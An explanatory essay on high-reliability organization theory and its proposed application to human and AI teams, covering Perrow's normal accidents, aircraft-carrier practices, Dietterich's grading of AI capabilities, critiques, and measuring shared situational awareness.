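# Human and AI teams as high-reliability units: shared awareness, anomaly detection and version tracking

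## High-reliability organizations and the idea of a joint human and AI team

A high-reliability organization (HRO) runs hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are the standard examples. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying such organizations in the mid-1980s, and hospitals have since adopted some of their habits. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich applied the idea to artificial intelligence in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). He pointed out that every AI system operates inside a human organization, so the people and the AI have to reach high reliability together wherever an error could be catastrophic.

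### Normal accidents and the Berkeley studies

HRO research grew out of an argument about whether the worst accidents can be avoided. In 1979 more than half the core of a reactor melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the accident and developed a bleak theory, which he published in 1984 as *Normal Accidents*. *Accidents, Normal*, his later encyclopedia entry on the theory, traces the meltdown to four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The control-room crew could easily have handled any one of them alone, but the four interacted in a way that nobody had foreseen. The instrument readings were correct but misleading, and the crew made matters worse by following their training. The whole core might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours in had not realized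 what the crew had missed.

Perrow generalized from this using two properties of systems. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that are unplanned or hard to see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has more of it than an assembly line. Tight coupling means that the system has little slack, so steps must follow a fixed order without delay, and a failure in one part spreads before anyone can isolate it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a dean can find a substitute for an absent teacher, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argues that in such a system a few small failures will eventually combine and defeat the safeguards. He calls the resulting accident "normal" because it is inherent in the system, even if it is rare.

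Perrow's claim is narrower than the title *Normal Accidents* suggests. He excluded Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the Challenger shuttle, which he attributed to large, avoidable mistakes. For the accidents his claim does cover, trying harder does not remove the problem, and he concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign some technologies. He also doubted that one organization could be centralized and decentralized at once, as he believed these systems require. He argued that tight coupling calls for central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organization sees the whole, while complexity calls for decentralized control, because only the people close to the work can make sense of an odd combination of small faults.

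Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, the founders of the Berkeley project, looked for organizations that should have failed badly according to Perrow's theory but had not. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) named US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control, and the electricity company Pacific Gas and Electric. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, a later history of the project, Roberts recalls that the group used close case studies because interviews and questionnaires are of little use to researchers who do not yet know the basics of what they are observing.

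Her history also repeats Rochlin's list of criteria for the label, of which two matter most. An HRO has to keep performing at a high level, so it cannot make itself safer by doing less. Its people also cannot learn the main task by ordinary trial and error, because after the first error they may not get another try.

The aircraft carrier is the strangest of the three cases. Its crew is young, nearly all of it is replaced about every forty months, and aircraft take off and land on a crowded deck at sea. Four engines below deck control the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing plane, and separate teams set each engine by hand for the weight and speed of every incoming plane. A setting meant for a heavier plane can tear out the tailhook, and one meant for a lighter plane can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck. In April 1987 the USS Enterprise made its 250,000th arrested landing,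 which comes to about a million settings, and Rochlin and his co-authors found no recorded case in which a wrong setting had led to the loss of an aircraft. For the Navy as a whole, they put the rate of wrong settings with serious consequences at about one in a million. They based that rate on the guesses of experienced deck officers and chiefs. The ships kept no record of wrong settings that were caught in time, so nobody knows how often the checks were needed.

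None of this refutes Perrow outright. Critics have since raised several objections to the HRO school, and Roberts concedes one of them, that its researchers mostly pick organizations that already look reliable and then study what they do.

### The five practices

In 1999 the organization theorists Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld synthesized the case studies. Earlier work had listed the conditions that reliable organizations share. The three theorists asked what people in these organizations do from moment to moment to keep small errors from growing. They described five practices, whose names have become the usual vocabulary of the field.

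**Preoccupation with failure** means that people in an HRO assume the system can fail in ways they have not seen yet. They study every known failure, and when a long time passes without one, they suspect that they have stopped looking. They pay close attention to anomalies and near misses. An anomaly is an observation that is improbable under the current model of the system and its surroundings. A near miss is an event that ended harmlessly but would have ended badly if circumstances or actions had been slightly different. This approach depends on people's willingness to report their own mistakes. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 paper, mentions a sailor who reported losing a tool. All the aircraft were grounded as a result, and the sailor received a commendation for the report.

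**Reluctance to simplify interpretations.** An odd event usually has an easy explanation, which may be wrong. HROs therefore employ people with different backgrounds, rotate them between jobs and have them challenge one another's conclusions. On an aircraft carrier, crew turnover has some of the same effect. Rochlin and colleagues describe young officers who arrive with new ideas and old chief petty officers who argue for tradition and experience, so that even standard procedures come under constant scrutiny. The researchers came to credit turnover with much of the ship's effectiveness, although it has drawbacks and they had expected it to be only a weakness.

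**Sensitivity to operations** means that at all times some group of people keeps deep situational awareness: they perceive what is happening, understand what it means and project what comes next. They keep asking whether known causes account for what the system is doing. During landings on a carrier, almost everyone involved takes part in a running conversation over several channels. It sounds like chatter to a visitor, but experienced crew members monitor it for deviations and react almost at once when something doesn't fit the routine. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be following the arresting-gear settings, which crew members repeat aloud in two different places.

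**Commitment to resilience** means rehearsing for the surprises that will get through. Teams practice recombining familiar procedures and forming new groups at short notice. A ship has no room to duplicate every department, so most officers and many senior enlisted sailors know several jobs besides their own. A carrier has only one Combat Direction Center, the room from which the crew directs the ship in combat, but every task done there has a backup somewhere aboard or elsewhere in the battle group.

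**Under-specified structure, or deference to expertise.** Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld called the last practice underspecification of structures, and Dietterich kept that wording in his 2018 note. Weick and Sutcliffe renamed it deference to expertise in their book *Managing the Unexpected*, and most later texts use the newer name. The organization chart leaves open who handles a problem, and the person who knows most about it takes charge, whatever their rank. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor has the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations immediately, without asking a superior. Superiors may criticize the decision later, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong. The patient-safety movement has brought the same rule into operating theatres, where any member of the surgical team may halt the operation.

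According to Roberts's history, routine decisions on these ships and in these control rooms follow the hierarchy, but experts make the decisions when the tempo rises or an emergency begins. If that description is right, an organization can escape Perrow's trap by being centralized at some times and decentralized at others. The arrangement is fragile, though. According to an account in APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, a US Navy submarine hit a Japanese fishing boat in part because a sonar operator and a technician did not question their commanding officer, although their job descriptions required them to.

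### Dietterich's proposal

Dietterich came to this literature through Aegis, an autonomous ship defence system on US Navy cruisers. In AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), a later version of his note, he writes that Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* drew his attention to the system. During the Iran–Iraq War, the cruiser Vincennes, which carried Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The Navy then overhauled its training for Aegis crews and adopted many HRO practices. Scharre concluded that only a high-reliability organization can safely use an autonomous weapon, and Dietterich extended this conclusion to AI in any setting where errors could be catastrophic.

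Dietterich wants engineers to build the five practices into the AI itself, so that it does some of the work of a crew member. This goes further than treating the AI as another piece of dangerous equipment, like a reactor, that an organization has to manage carefully. The AI should check its own behaviour, the team's behaviour and the surroundings for anomalies and near misses. It should combine several different models so that an error in one does not decide the outcome, much as a carrier's crew benefits from people who see things differently. It should be predictable enough for the team to anticipate what it will do. It should also be able to identify the limits of its own expertise and the strengths of each colleague, so that it can route a problem to the right person. Dietterich adds that organizations unable to reach high reliability should not deploy such systems, and that the AI should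 be able to halt operations when the human team is breaking down.

The people on the team are mainly operators, who direct, supervise or work beside the AI system while it runs. The AI may be a narrow tool, such as an autopilot, or an agent, which is an AI system that takes actions through tools over many steps.

Dietterich turned the proposal into something closer to a research programme in a talk at a workshop in Canberra. *Editorial to "Decision theory and the future of AI"* (Liu, Hartmann and Price, 2021) dates the talk to 2019. Dietterich's *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence* starts from the first HRO practice, which is to assume that there are failure modes nobody knows about. To survive them, a system must maintain situational awareness, detect anomalies and near misses, explain them, and improvise a repair or workaround. The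 person with the greatest expertise makes the final decision. Dietterich then graded the state of the art on each of these four functions from A to F, first for an AI system working alone and then for a team of people and AI.

| Function | AI alone | Human and AI team | Dietterich's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain situational awareness | A | C | Alone: mature methods. Team: poor interfaces, poor communication |
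| Detect anomalies and near misses | B | C | Alone: trouble with high-dimensional data and changing systems. Team: some use of feedback from users |
| Explain anomalies and near misses | D | D | Only basic techniques in both cases |
| Improvise solutions | F | D | Team: planning shared between person and software |

These letter grades are one researcher's judgements at the time of the talk, and their overall pattern is more informative than the individual grades. He briefly explained most of them but gave no scoring method, and they predate the spread of AI agents built on language models.

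Take the drop from A to C in the first row. For a machine on its own, situational awareness is a problem in probability that engineers know how to handle. The software assigns a probability to each state the world might be in and corrects those probabilities whenever a sensor reading comes in:

P(state | reading) ∝ P(reading | state) × P(state)

In words, a state becomes more probable if it would have made the reading likely. The software then projects the result one step ahead, using a model of how the system changes over time, and repeats the cycle. The Kalman filter, an old and well-understood algorithm, does this for many kinds of system. In a team, the software also has to convey its estimate to the operators and take account of what they know and do not know. The operators need a sound mental model of how the AI behaves and when it errs. Dietterich thought designers were handling this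 communication between people and software badly.

The grade for improvisation moves the other way, from F to D. An automated planner searches for a solution within its model of the system, but the emergencies that call for improvisation are often those the model no longer fits. People can look for solutions outside the model. As an example of how the two might combine, Dietterich gives mixed-initiative planning, in which a person and a program build a plan together, and cites systems such as MAPGEN, a planner for space missions. The person can ask the program to plan for every goal or only a chosen few, and can then move an activity, delete one or relax a constraint by hand. After each change, the program checks the plan against every time and resource limit and repairs any violations. This is useful but falls well short of a deck crew inventing a new procedure under pressure, so a D seems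 about right.

Explanation received a D in both columns. The methods of the time could show that a reading was far outside its usual range, but did little to explain why.

The team gets lower grades than the AI alone in two areas, but Dietterich argues that there is no real choice between a team and an AI working alone. Even a very powerful AI system will have people around it who decide what goals to give it, how much autonomy to allow it, when to trust it and how much it may learn on the job. If those people misunderstand the system, its own A in situational awareness will not prevent their mistakes.

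Dietterich (2021), in *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, repeated the same eight grades two years later. He also added a requirement under situational awareness that the people on the team must know which version of the AI they are using and when its developers last updated or retrained it.

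## Does the case for copying high-reliability organizations hold?

Dietterich's 2018 note is only a few pages long and leaves much of its argument implicit. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Powerful technology magnifies the errors of the people who design and use it.
2. A human organization runs every AI system.
3. Some organizations run hazardous technology with very low error rates.
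4. Their practices cause those low rates.
5. A team that includes an AI can adopt the same practices and benefit in the same way.

The claims about magnified errors and human organizations are enough to show that high reliability would be worth having wherever an AI's mistakes could be catastrophic. The case for achieving it by copying aircraft carriers depends on the other claims, all of which critics have challenged.

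To illustrate magnification, Dietterich compares an angry man who has only his fists with the same man holding a machine gun, who can kill hundreds in minutes. The comparison is hard to dispute as a point about how much harm one error can do, but it leaves open whether AI makes errors more or less frequent. Accidents seem to be the right thing to worry about, at least on the early record. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) reviewed the 92 incidents then listed in a public database of AI failures and found some degree of malicious intent in only eight.

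The claim about organizations is close to true, although one person can run a downloaded model alone. But several organizations usually share the responsibility. Williams and Yampolskiy name the owner, operator, manufacturer and designer as parties who might be to blame for an accident. Dietterich writes mainly about the organization that uses the AI, but a hospital or a police force has little power over how its supplier's engineers treat their own failures.

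### Low error rates and their causes

Roberts proposed that an organization qualifies as an HRO if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that nearly every hazardous organization still in business would pass this test, because a plant that could fail in any given second has tens of thousands of chances to fail in one working day. They prefer to compare accident rates for a given activity over a common period, and they write that carrier landings then look relatively dangerous beside many other high-risk activities. This is compatible with the Enterprise's low error rate in setting its arresting gear, which is only one step in a landing and so can't show how safe carrier flying is as a whole.

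Another problem, which Roberts concedes, is that researchers chose organizations to study because they were successful. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out that a good record does not show that the observed practices produced it. Organizations that failed may have had the same practices, and nobody looked. Choosing successes was a reasonable way to dispute Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable, since a single complex, tightly coupled system that ran safely for decades would cast doubt on it. But Dietterich's argument requires that the practices caused the safety, which only a comparison with less successful organizations could show.

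Leveson and colleagues also offer slack as a rival explanation for the safety of HROs. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors that barely interact, limits handoffs between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers usually have time to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can delay its planes or send them elsewhere. If that is right, the classic HROs were never tightly coupled, and their safety fits Perrow's theory fairly well. Slack and vigilance can both matter, since the deck crew's cross-checks catch errors that spacing alone would not. But a company that trained its staff in the five practices while letting AI agents act instantly on many connected systems might be copying the less important part of what keeps HROs safe.

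The political scientist Scott Sagan tried the two theories on a harder case, the US nuclear arsenal, in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. From outside, the arsenal looks like an HRO, since no weapon has ever detonated by accident. In formerly classified archives, however, Sagan found a history of close calls. *Limits of safety*, a conference abstract on the same research, gives three reasons to expect them:

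- Extra safety devices often create hidden ways for several safeguards to fail together.
- Tight coupling spreads a failure quickly.
- People inside the organization have narrow interests of their own, which limit what it learns from accidents and near-accidents.

An HRO researcher can answer that a close call shows the defences worked. Leveson and colleagues grant that the same archive can be read as a record of luck or of robust protection. Sagan's point about interests is harder to answer, because learning from failure depends on people reporting it honestly.

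Williams and Yampolskiy report another reply, from Shrivastava and colleagues, who think both theories are right about different periods. At first, a well-trained organization follows its procedures and handles trouble well. Its staff then find quicker ways of working, and local practice slowly moves away from the written rules, which is known as practical drift. A good safety record makes everyone more comfortable with this. Then an emergency or a special mission suddenly requires close coordination that the organization can no longer manage, and it has the kind of accident Perrow described. This account is plausible, but it makes the theory very difficult to test, because after any accident a defender can say that the organization had already stopped being an HRO. Williams and Yampolskiy acknowledge that defenders would say so.

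### Reliable parts and safe systems

Leveson and colleagues think the HRO school confuses reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can produce chemicals very reliably while poisoning its neighbours.

Their best example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as engineers had expected. The programmers had been told that signals from the legs meant touchdown, so the software shut off the engines too early. The legs, software and engines all met their specifications, but the designers had not accounted for how they would interact. Organizations can fail in the same way. Before the ferry disaster at Zeebrugge in Belgium,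 different people decided on the ship, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable. Each decision may have been sensible locally, but nobody saw how they would combine.

Dietterich's advice to build AI from several diverse models is a form of redundancy, which works only when the parts fail independently. The space shuttle Challenger had a second O-ring to back up the first, but one ring's failure led to the other's, and confidence in the backup had helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather. Dulac and colleagues give another example, the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, causing part of the core to melt.

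Dietterich wants the AI to monitor the whole system, including the people, so the criticism applies more to his use of redundancy than to the rest of his proposal. He leaves out the cheaper remedy that Leveson and colleagues prefer, which is to remove the hazard or loosen the connections between parts of the system before asking anyone to be vigilant. An organization could do this and also have the AI monitor the system.

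### The evidence from hospitals

Hospitals offer the closest thing to a direct test of whether HRO practices transfer to a new setting, because many adopted the principles deliberately. In *Implementing high-reliability organization principles into practice*, Veazie, Peterson and Bourne (2022) reviewed 23 articles published between 2010 and 2019, only nine of which evaluated the results of adopting the principles. Adoption was associated with better outcomes, but the reviewers rated the evidence as low and asked for studies with concurrent control groups, meaning similar hospitals followed over the same years without the programme. Without these groups, researchers can't separate the programme's effect from other improvements at the time.

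The US Veterans Health Administration piloted high-reliability principles at one of its hospitals for three years, from 2016 to 2018. *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022), which describes the pilot, acknowledges that there is no consensus on the direct impact of adopting the principles. *Safety III*, a critique by systems-safety researchers, argues that progress on preventable harm has been limited outside a few targeted areas since a landmark US report on medical error in 1999. This is weak evidence against high-reliability methods, because it covers healthcare as a whole, including hospitals that never tried them.

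Leveson and colleagues explain why high-reliability practices might be difficult to transfer. An aircraft carrier can usually cancel a landing with little loss, but a doctor who withholds a risky treatment leaves the patient with the risks of the disease, so "put safety first" doesn't tell the doctor which to choose. Many uses of AI will resemble the hospital more than the carrier in this respect. Judging by the hospital studies, the practices probably help somewhat, but nobody knows how much.

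### Stable technology and fast-changing models

The classic HROs understood their equipment very well. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that such organizations work with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations" and that their technical processes are relatively stable. Leveson and colleagues noted that air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years, and that aircraft carriers had seen only a few major changes in about 75 years, such as jet aircraft and the angled flight deck. AI developers, by contrast, replace their models within months, and even the people who build a large neural network cannot explain much of what it does.

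The Space Shuttle is a closer comparison. Dulac and colleagues report that foam had been breaking off its fuel tank for two decades without engineers fully understanding why. At any time, NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force, each allowing the Shuttle to fly with a potential problem that had not been fully resolved. The Shuttle had just over 4,000 components in its most critical categories. NASA was also under schedule pressure. Before the Columbia accident, managers told Shuttle employees that safety came first, while employees received screensavers that counted down the seconds to a deadline for the International Space Station. AI companies racing to release products face the same kind of conflict between schedule and safety.

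HRO researchers can partly answer this objection. Preoccupation with failure already allows for unknown dangers, and a team working with an unfamiliar AI model has more reason to think that way than a deck crew does. But this argument supports the advice without relying on the safety record that made it persuasive, and that record comes from places where the technology rarely surprised anyone. For the record to apply to an organization using AI, the organization would have to change more slowly, perhaps by keeping one model version in service for longer.

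### When an organization should not use the technology

Dietterich's second lesson is that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot achieve high reliability. His example is face recognition. South Wales Police published results from 15 deployments at public events, in which the system correctly matched 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms. The share of alerts that were wrong is therefore

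2,451 / (2,451 + 234) = 91.3%

Dietterich calls the 91.3% figure the false alarm rate, which is easy to misread as the share of passers-by whom the system misidentified. That share would be the number of false alerts divided by the number of scanned faces that were not on the watchlist. If the cameras had scanned 500,000 such faces, for example, the system would have wrongly flagged about 0.5% of them.

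Both figures can be true at once because wanted people are rare in a crowd. Let *w* be the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, *f* the chance that the system flags someone who is not on it, and *t* the chance that it flags someone who is. Then

share of alerts that are wrong = *f*(1 − *w*) / [*f*(1 − *w*) + *tw*]

Suppose *f* is 0.5% and *t* is 90%. If one passer-by in 2,000 is on the list, about 92% of alerts are wrong. If one in 20 is, only about 10% are. Police can raise the threshold for a match, which reduces false alarms but lets more wanted people through.

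A staffed control room could handle the Welsh force's alerts, about 179 per deployment. Dietterich did not know the force's procedures, but he could imagine staff checking every alert, looking for patterns in the errors, and keeping the warrant list and its photographs accurate. He contrasted this with a proposal to put face recognition in US police body cameras. An officer alone with someone believed to be armed has no time to check a match, and a false one could get that person shot.

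The 91.3% figure would not carry over to body cameras, since officers meet a different mix of people and the threshold might be different too. The argument doesn't depend on that figure, because even one wrong alert in ten would be far too many if the officer has to act on each within seconds. Its weak point is the word "impossible". A police force might send body-camera alerts to a control room and have someone check them before they reach the officer, so the lesson should apply to a particular way of using the technology and not to the camera itself. The argument also gives no threshold for when an organization is reliable enough, and Roberts's test is too easy to pass to supply one. Still, this is the part of Dietterich's case that depends least on HRO theory, since it requires only that people have the time and information to catch the AI's errors before they do harm.

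### HRO ideas in AI since 2018

Later writers have applied the analogy to the companies that build AI and to the design of agents. *High Reliability Orgs and AI Companies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urges companies that plan to carefully build very powerful AI to start becoming highly reliable now, since more people will resist a change of culture once the company is larger. The Alignment Forum's *High Reliability Organizations*, a short wiki entry, is more cautious and warns that AI companies differ in their feedback loops and kinds of jobs from the organizations that researchers studied.

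*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) offers the most literal translation of the five practices. For each practice, it proposes one change to a coding agent, an AI agent that writes software.

| HRO practice | Proposed change to the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Reserve the highest reward in training for code that runs successfully as a whole, with little or no reward for single steps |
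| Reluctance to simplify | Run the code before accepting a change |
| Sensitivity to operations | Have several agents examine the critical parts, for example by debating them |
| Commitment to resilience | Give a separate agent the job of finding and fixing bugs |
| Deference to expertise | Let a subordinate agent refuse the lead agent's order, through negotiation, if the task is unsafe or it lacks the right tools |

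Some of these are closer to the original than others. Letting a subordinate refuse an unsafe order closely matches the carrier's rule. Rewarding only the finished program is a strange version of preoccupation with failure, since carriers pay so much attention to small errors along the way. The table covers only the agents, not the joint human and AI team that Dietterich had in mind. Xian and colleagues warn that a group of agents cannot simply adopt the structure of a human organization, partly because language models do not consistently keep to their assigned roles over a long exchange.

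They do define what success would mean. An organizational principle *H* is worth adopting if it raises a system's average score *R* over a set of tasks above its score with a baseline principle *H*₀:

E[*R*(*S*; *H*)] > E[*R*(*S*; *H*₀)]

Here *S* is the system and E is the average over the tasks. Their paper is a proposal, with no experiment that makes this comparison for the five practices.

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) do claim a measured benefit in *The Six Sigma Agent*. They work for Lyzr, a company that sells AI agents, and cite the theory of high-reliability organizations as one of their two inspirations. Their system breaks a job into small steps, gives each step to several language models, and takes the majority answer. If each model errs 5% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five is wrong in about 0.12% of cases. The full system starts with five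 votes and goes up to 13 when they are divided. The paper reports that this system makes 3.4 errors per million steps on work such as checking invoices and analysing contracts.

Independence is the weak point here, as it was with Challenger's O-rings. Patel and colleagues give a formula for models whose errors are correlated:

error ≤ (1 − *ρ*) × (error if independent) + *ρp*

where *p* is the error rate of one model and *ρ* is the correlation. They report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different companies. With *p* at 5%, the last term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the advertised rate. The formula is an upper limit, so the true rate could be lower, but it offers no guarantee of anything near 3.4. Patel and colleagues also state that a system of 11 models could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. Their own formula gives a very different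 answer: 11 models miss the target even with no correlation, and 13 could tolerate only about 0.00005. They concede that voting cannot correct an error that all the models share. In any case, the experiment tests majority voting, which is one kind of redundancy, and not the habits of a high-reliability team.

None of these works compares a human and AI team that follows the five practices with a similar team that does not. Such a comparison would need good measures of reliability, which are starting to appear. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws four dimensions of reliability from safety-critical engineering and applies them to agents. Its concerns include how much an agent's results vary, because an acceptable average can hide unpredictable behaviour, and how serious its failures are. The paper also warns that a more capable agent is not automatically more reliable,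 so researchers would have to measure reliability separately for each new model they test.

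## Shared situational awareness

Dietterich's grade for situational awareness fell more than his other grades when he moved from assessing an AI alone to assessing a team. Software can keep an accurate picture of a situation while the people working with it have a different one. To see how that happens, we need a definition of awareness that applies to both software and people, and a way to measure it.

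### Endsley's three levels

The usual definition of situational awareness comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1988 divided it into perception, comprehension and projection. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of the research for the US military, repeats her wording. For example, an operator watching a storage tank at a chemical plant perceives that the tank is 82% full and that the outlet valve is supposed to be open. She comprehends that the level should be falling but isn't, so the valve may be stuck. She projects that the tank will overflow within the hour unless somebody acts.

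Each level depends on the one before it, but getting one right does not guarantee the next. An operator can read every gauge correctly and still not realize that a valve is stuck. An AI agent makes the same kind of error when it reads every message on a network correctly but mistakes a live system for a test environment.

The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies, many in military settings, in which situational awareness predicted performance. This is good evidence that the two are correlated, but it doesn't show how much one causes the other, since skilled operators may simply be better at both.

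### Team awareness and shared awareness

Team situational awareness is the degree to which each member has the awareness their own job requires. Shared situational awareness is the degree to which members have the same correct picture of what their jobs have in common. A team can have high team situational awareness even when its members see quite different things.

Suppose a storm is approaching a military operation. The air planner knows it will ground the helicopters until noon. The ground planner knows it will flood the supply road by ten. Each knows everything their own job requires, so they have team awareness but no common picture of the storm. This is harmless as long as their jobs stay separate. Then the road floods, and the ground planner decides to send the supplies by helicopter. Both jobs now depend on the noon restriction, but only the air planner knows about it.

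A team needs to notice when two jobs start to overlap, but its members don't all need to know everything. The National Academies recommend displays built around each role, with filters that let people see a colleague's view of the situation when they need it. They expect mismatches in awareness to be common between people and AI, because the two take in information through different sensors and interpret it with different models.

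### Measuring awareness

Endsley also devised the best-known test of awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. While an operator works in a simulator, researchers freeze the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask her questions about all three levels of awareness, such as how full the tank is, whether the valve is working and how full the tank will be in ten minutes. They compare her answers with the true state of the simulation, so they don't have to rely on how aware she feels. The simulation then continues. Critics object that a freeze interrupts the work and partly tests memory, since an operator who knows where to find a number has less reason to remember it.

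Researchers can adapt the same test for an AI. If the software keeps explicit probabilities, they can read them at the freeze and score them by how much probability they gave to the true state. A language-model agent has no such probabilities to read. Researchers could instead copy the agent at the freeze, question the copy and then discard it, so that the questions don't affect the original's work. But the copy's answers might not match whatever drives the agent's actions, so a careful test would also check whether the original's next action makes sense given those answers.

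To measure shared awareness, researchers would pause a simulation, ask the operator and the AI the same questions, and compare both sets of answers with the truth. Comparing the answers only with each other would miss shared errors. For example, if both believed a stuck valve was working, their answers would match and the tank would still overflow.

### How a machine keeps its picture

The updating rule behind Dietterich's A grade is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in terms of odds. Suppose that on past experience the valve has a 10% chance of being faulty. An alarm then gives two readings, each four times likelier if the valve is faulty than if it is working. The prior odds of a fault are 0.10 to 0.90, or 1 to 9, and each reading multiplies them by four:

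(1/9) × 4 × 4 = 16/9

P(fault) = 16 / (16 + 9) = 0.64

After the first reading alone, the odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31. An operator who has seen neither reading still puts the probability at 0.10. Both figures are correct given the information behind them.

The disagreement carries over into projection. Suppose the tank has a 50% chance of overflowing in the next hour if the valve is faulty and a 1% chance if it isn't. The AI then predicts an overflow with probability

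0.64 × 0.50 + 0.36 × 0.01 = 0.32

The same calculation with the operator's figure of 0.10 gives about 0.06. She expects a quiet hour, while the AI forecasts a nearly one-in-three chance of a spill.

The calculation treats the two readings as independent evidence. If both come from a jammed sensor repeating the same reading, the second adds no evidence and the probability should have stayed at 0.31. An AI whose model doesn't account for jammed sensors would still report 0.64.

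### What the AI and the operator need to tell each other

The AI could report every change in its estimate, but most changes make no difference to what anyone should do. Suppose that stopping the plant costs 4 units, while letting a fault run its course costs 10. Stopping is worthwhile when

10 × P(fault) > 4

that is, when the probability of a fault is above 0.40. The first reading takes the AI to 0.31, so the plant should keep running and the message can wait. The second takes it to 0.64. Continuing now has an expected cost of 6.4 against 4 for stopping, but the operator, still at 0.10, will continue. Silence at this point costs the team 2.4 units on average. A sensible rule is therefore to speak up when the information would change what somebody ought to do.

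What should the message contain? If the operator has no information of her own, "64% chance of a fault" is enough. But suppose a technician has just told her that the flow through the valve looks normal, which is four times likelier if the valve is working. Putting all the evidence together gives

(1/9) × 16 × (1/4) = 4/9

which is a probability of 0.31, and the plant should keep running. If she simply adopts the AI's figure, she will stop it unnecessarily. If she ignores the AI, she will be far too confident that all is well, at about 0.03. To reach the right answer, the AI has to pass on its evidence and how strong that evidence is, and she has to tell it about the technician.

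The AI also needs to know what she has already seen. If she heard the first alarm herself, her estimate is already 0.31. If the AI then reports both readings as new, she will count the first one twice and arrive at 0.88. Avoiding this requires some record of the AI's beliefs about people as well as valves.

Information often fails to get from people to the machine. Dietterich's example is an autopilot that cannot receive instructions directly from air traffic control. The co-pilot has to enter each new instruction by hand, and more instructions come in crowded skies, when the co-pilot has the least attention to spare. The autopilot's position data can be correct, and it can still follow a route that the controllers have just changed.

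### Why sending everything fails

Sending people everything and letting them pick out what they need can hide important information, even though it may seem safer. Dietterich's list of past automation failures includes hundreds of unimportant alarms and displays so complex that they bury the important facts. If a system sends 300 messages in an eight-hour shift and each takes 20 seconds to read and judge, the operator spends an hour and forty minutes on them. If only three of the messages matter, she also learns that she can ignore 99 in 100, and may then miss one of the three.

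Storing everything in a shared repository has similar problems. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) studied two teams and also described their own group's experience with AI agents. One of the teams, a small scientific group, kept its notes, specifications and earlier work in a repository that both people and agents could read. Team members did not necessarily check it for updates, it did not highlight changes, and agents did not reliably bring up old material when it became relevant. The researchers' own repository held 186 meeting transcripts alongside written goals that were sometimes out of date. Agents consulted the written goals first, even where the team's thinking had since changed in discussion.

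These are three small qualitative cases, one of them about the researchers themselves, so they illustrate the problem without showing how common it is. One remedy did seem to help. The scientific team had an agent ask structured questions one at a time before it wrote any code, and people often answered them together. Once, three team members gave three different answers to the same question. They all had access to the same files, and reading more of those files presumably wouldn't have revealed the disagreement.

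In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that agents undermine the assumption that regular updates will maintain a team's shared picture. An agent chooses its next steps as it goes, and its tools, memory or underlying model can change between sessions. A person could understand an agent's plan at nine o'clock and have no idea what it is doing by ten. Lou and colleagues even argue that people can share awareness with an agent while losing real oversight of it. They have no experiment to support their argument, but it suggests that an agent should report when it departs from a plan that someone has approved, and that routine progress reports are a poor substitute.

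### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the ship shot the airliner down. In his slides, Dietterich attributes the mistake to both the crew and Aegis. But the Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from data recordings that Aegis had worked as designed. The system had tracked an aircraft that was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code.

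Some people in the ship's combat information centre, however, reported that the plane was descending towards the ship and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigators thought an operator had probably left his identification equipment set to the range of the airport, and that it picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground there. They suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort the data without realizing it. They also concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

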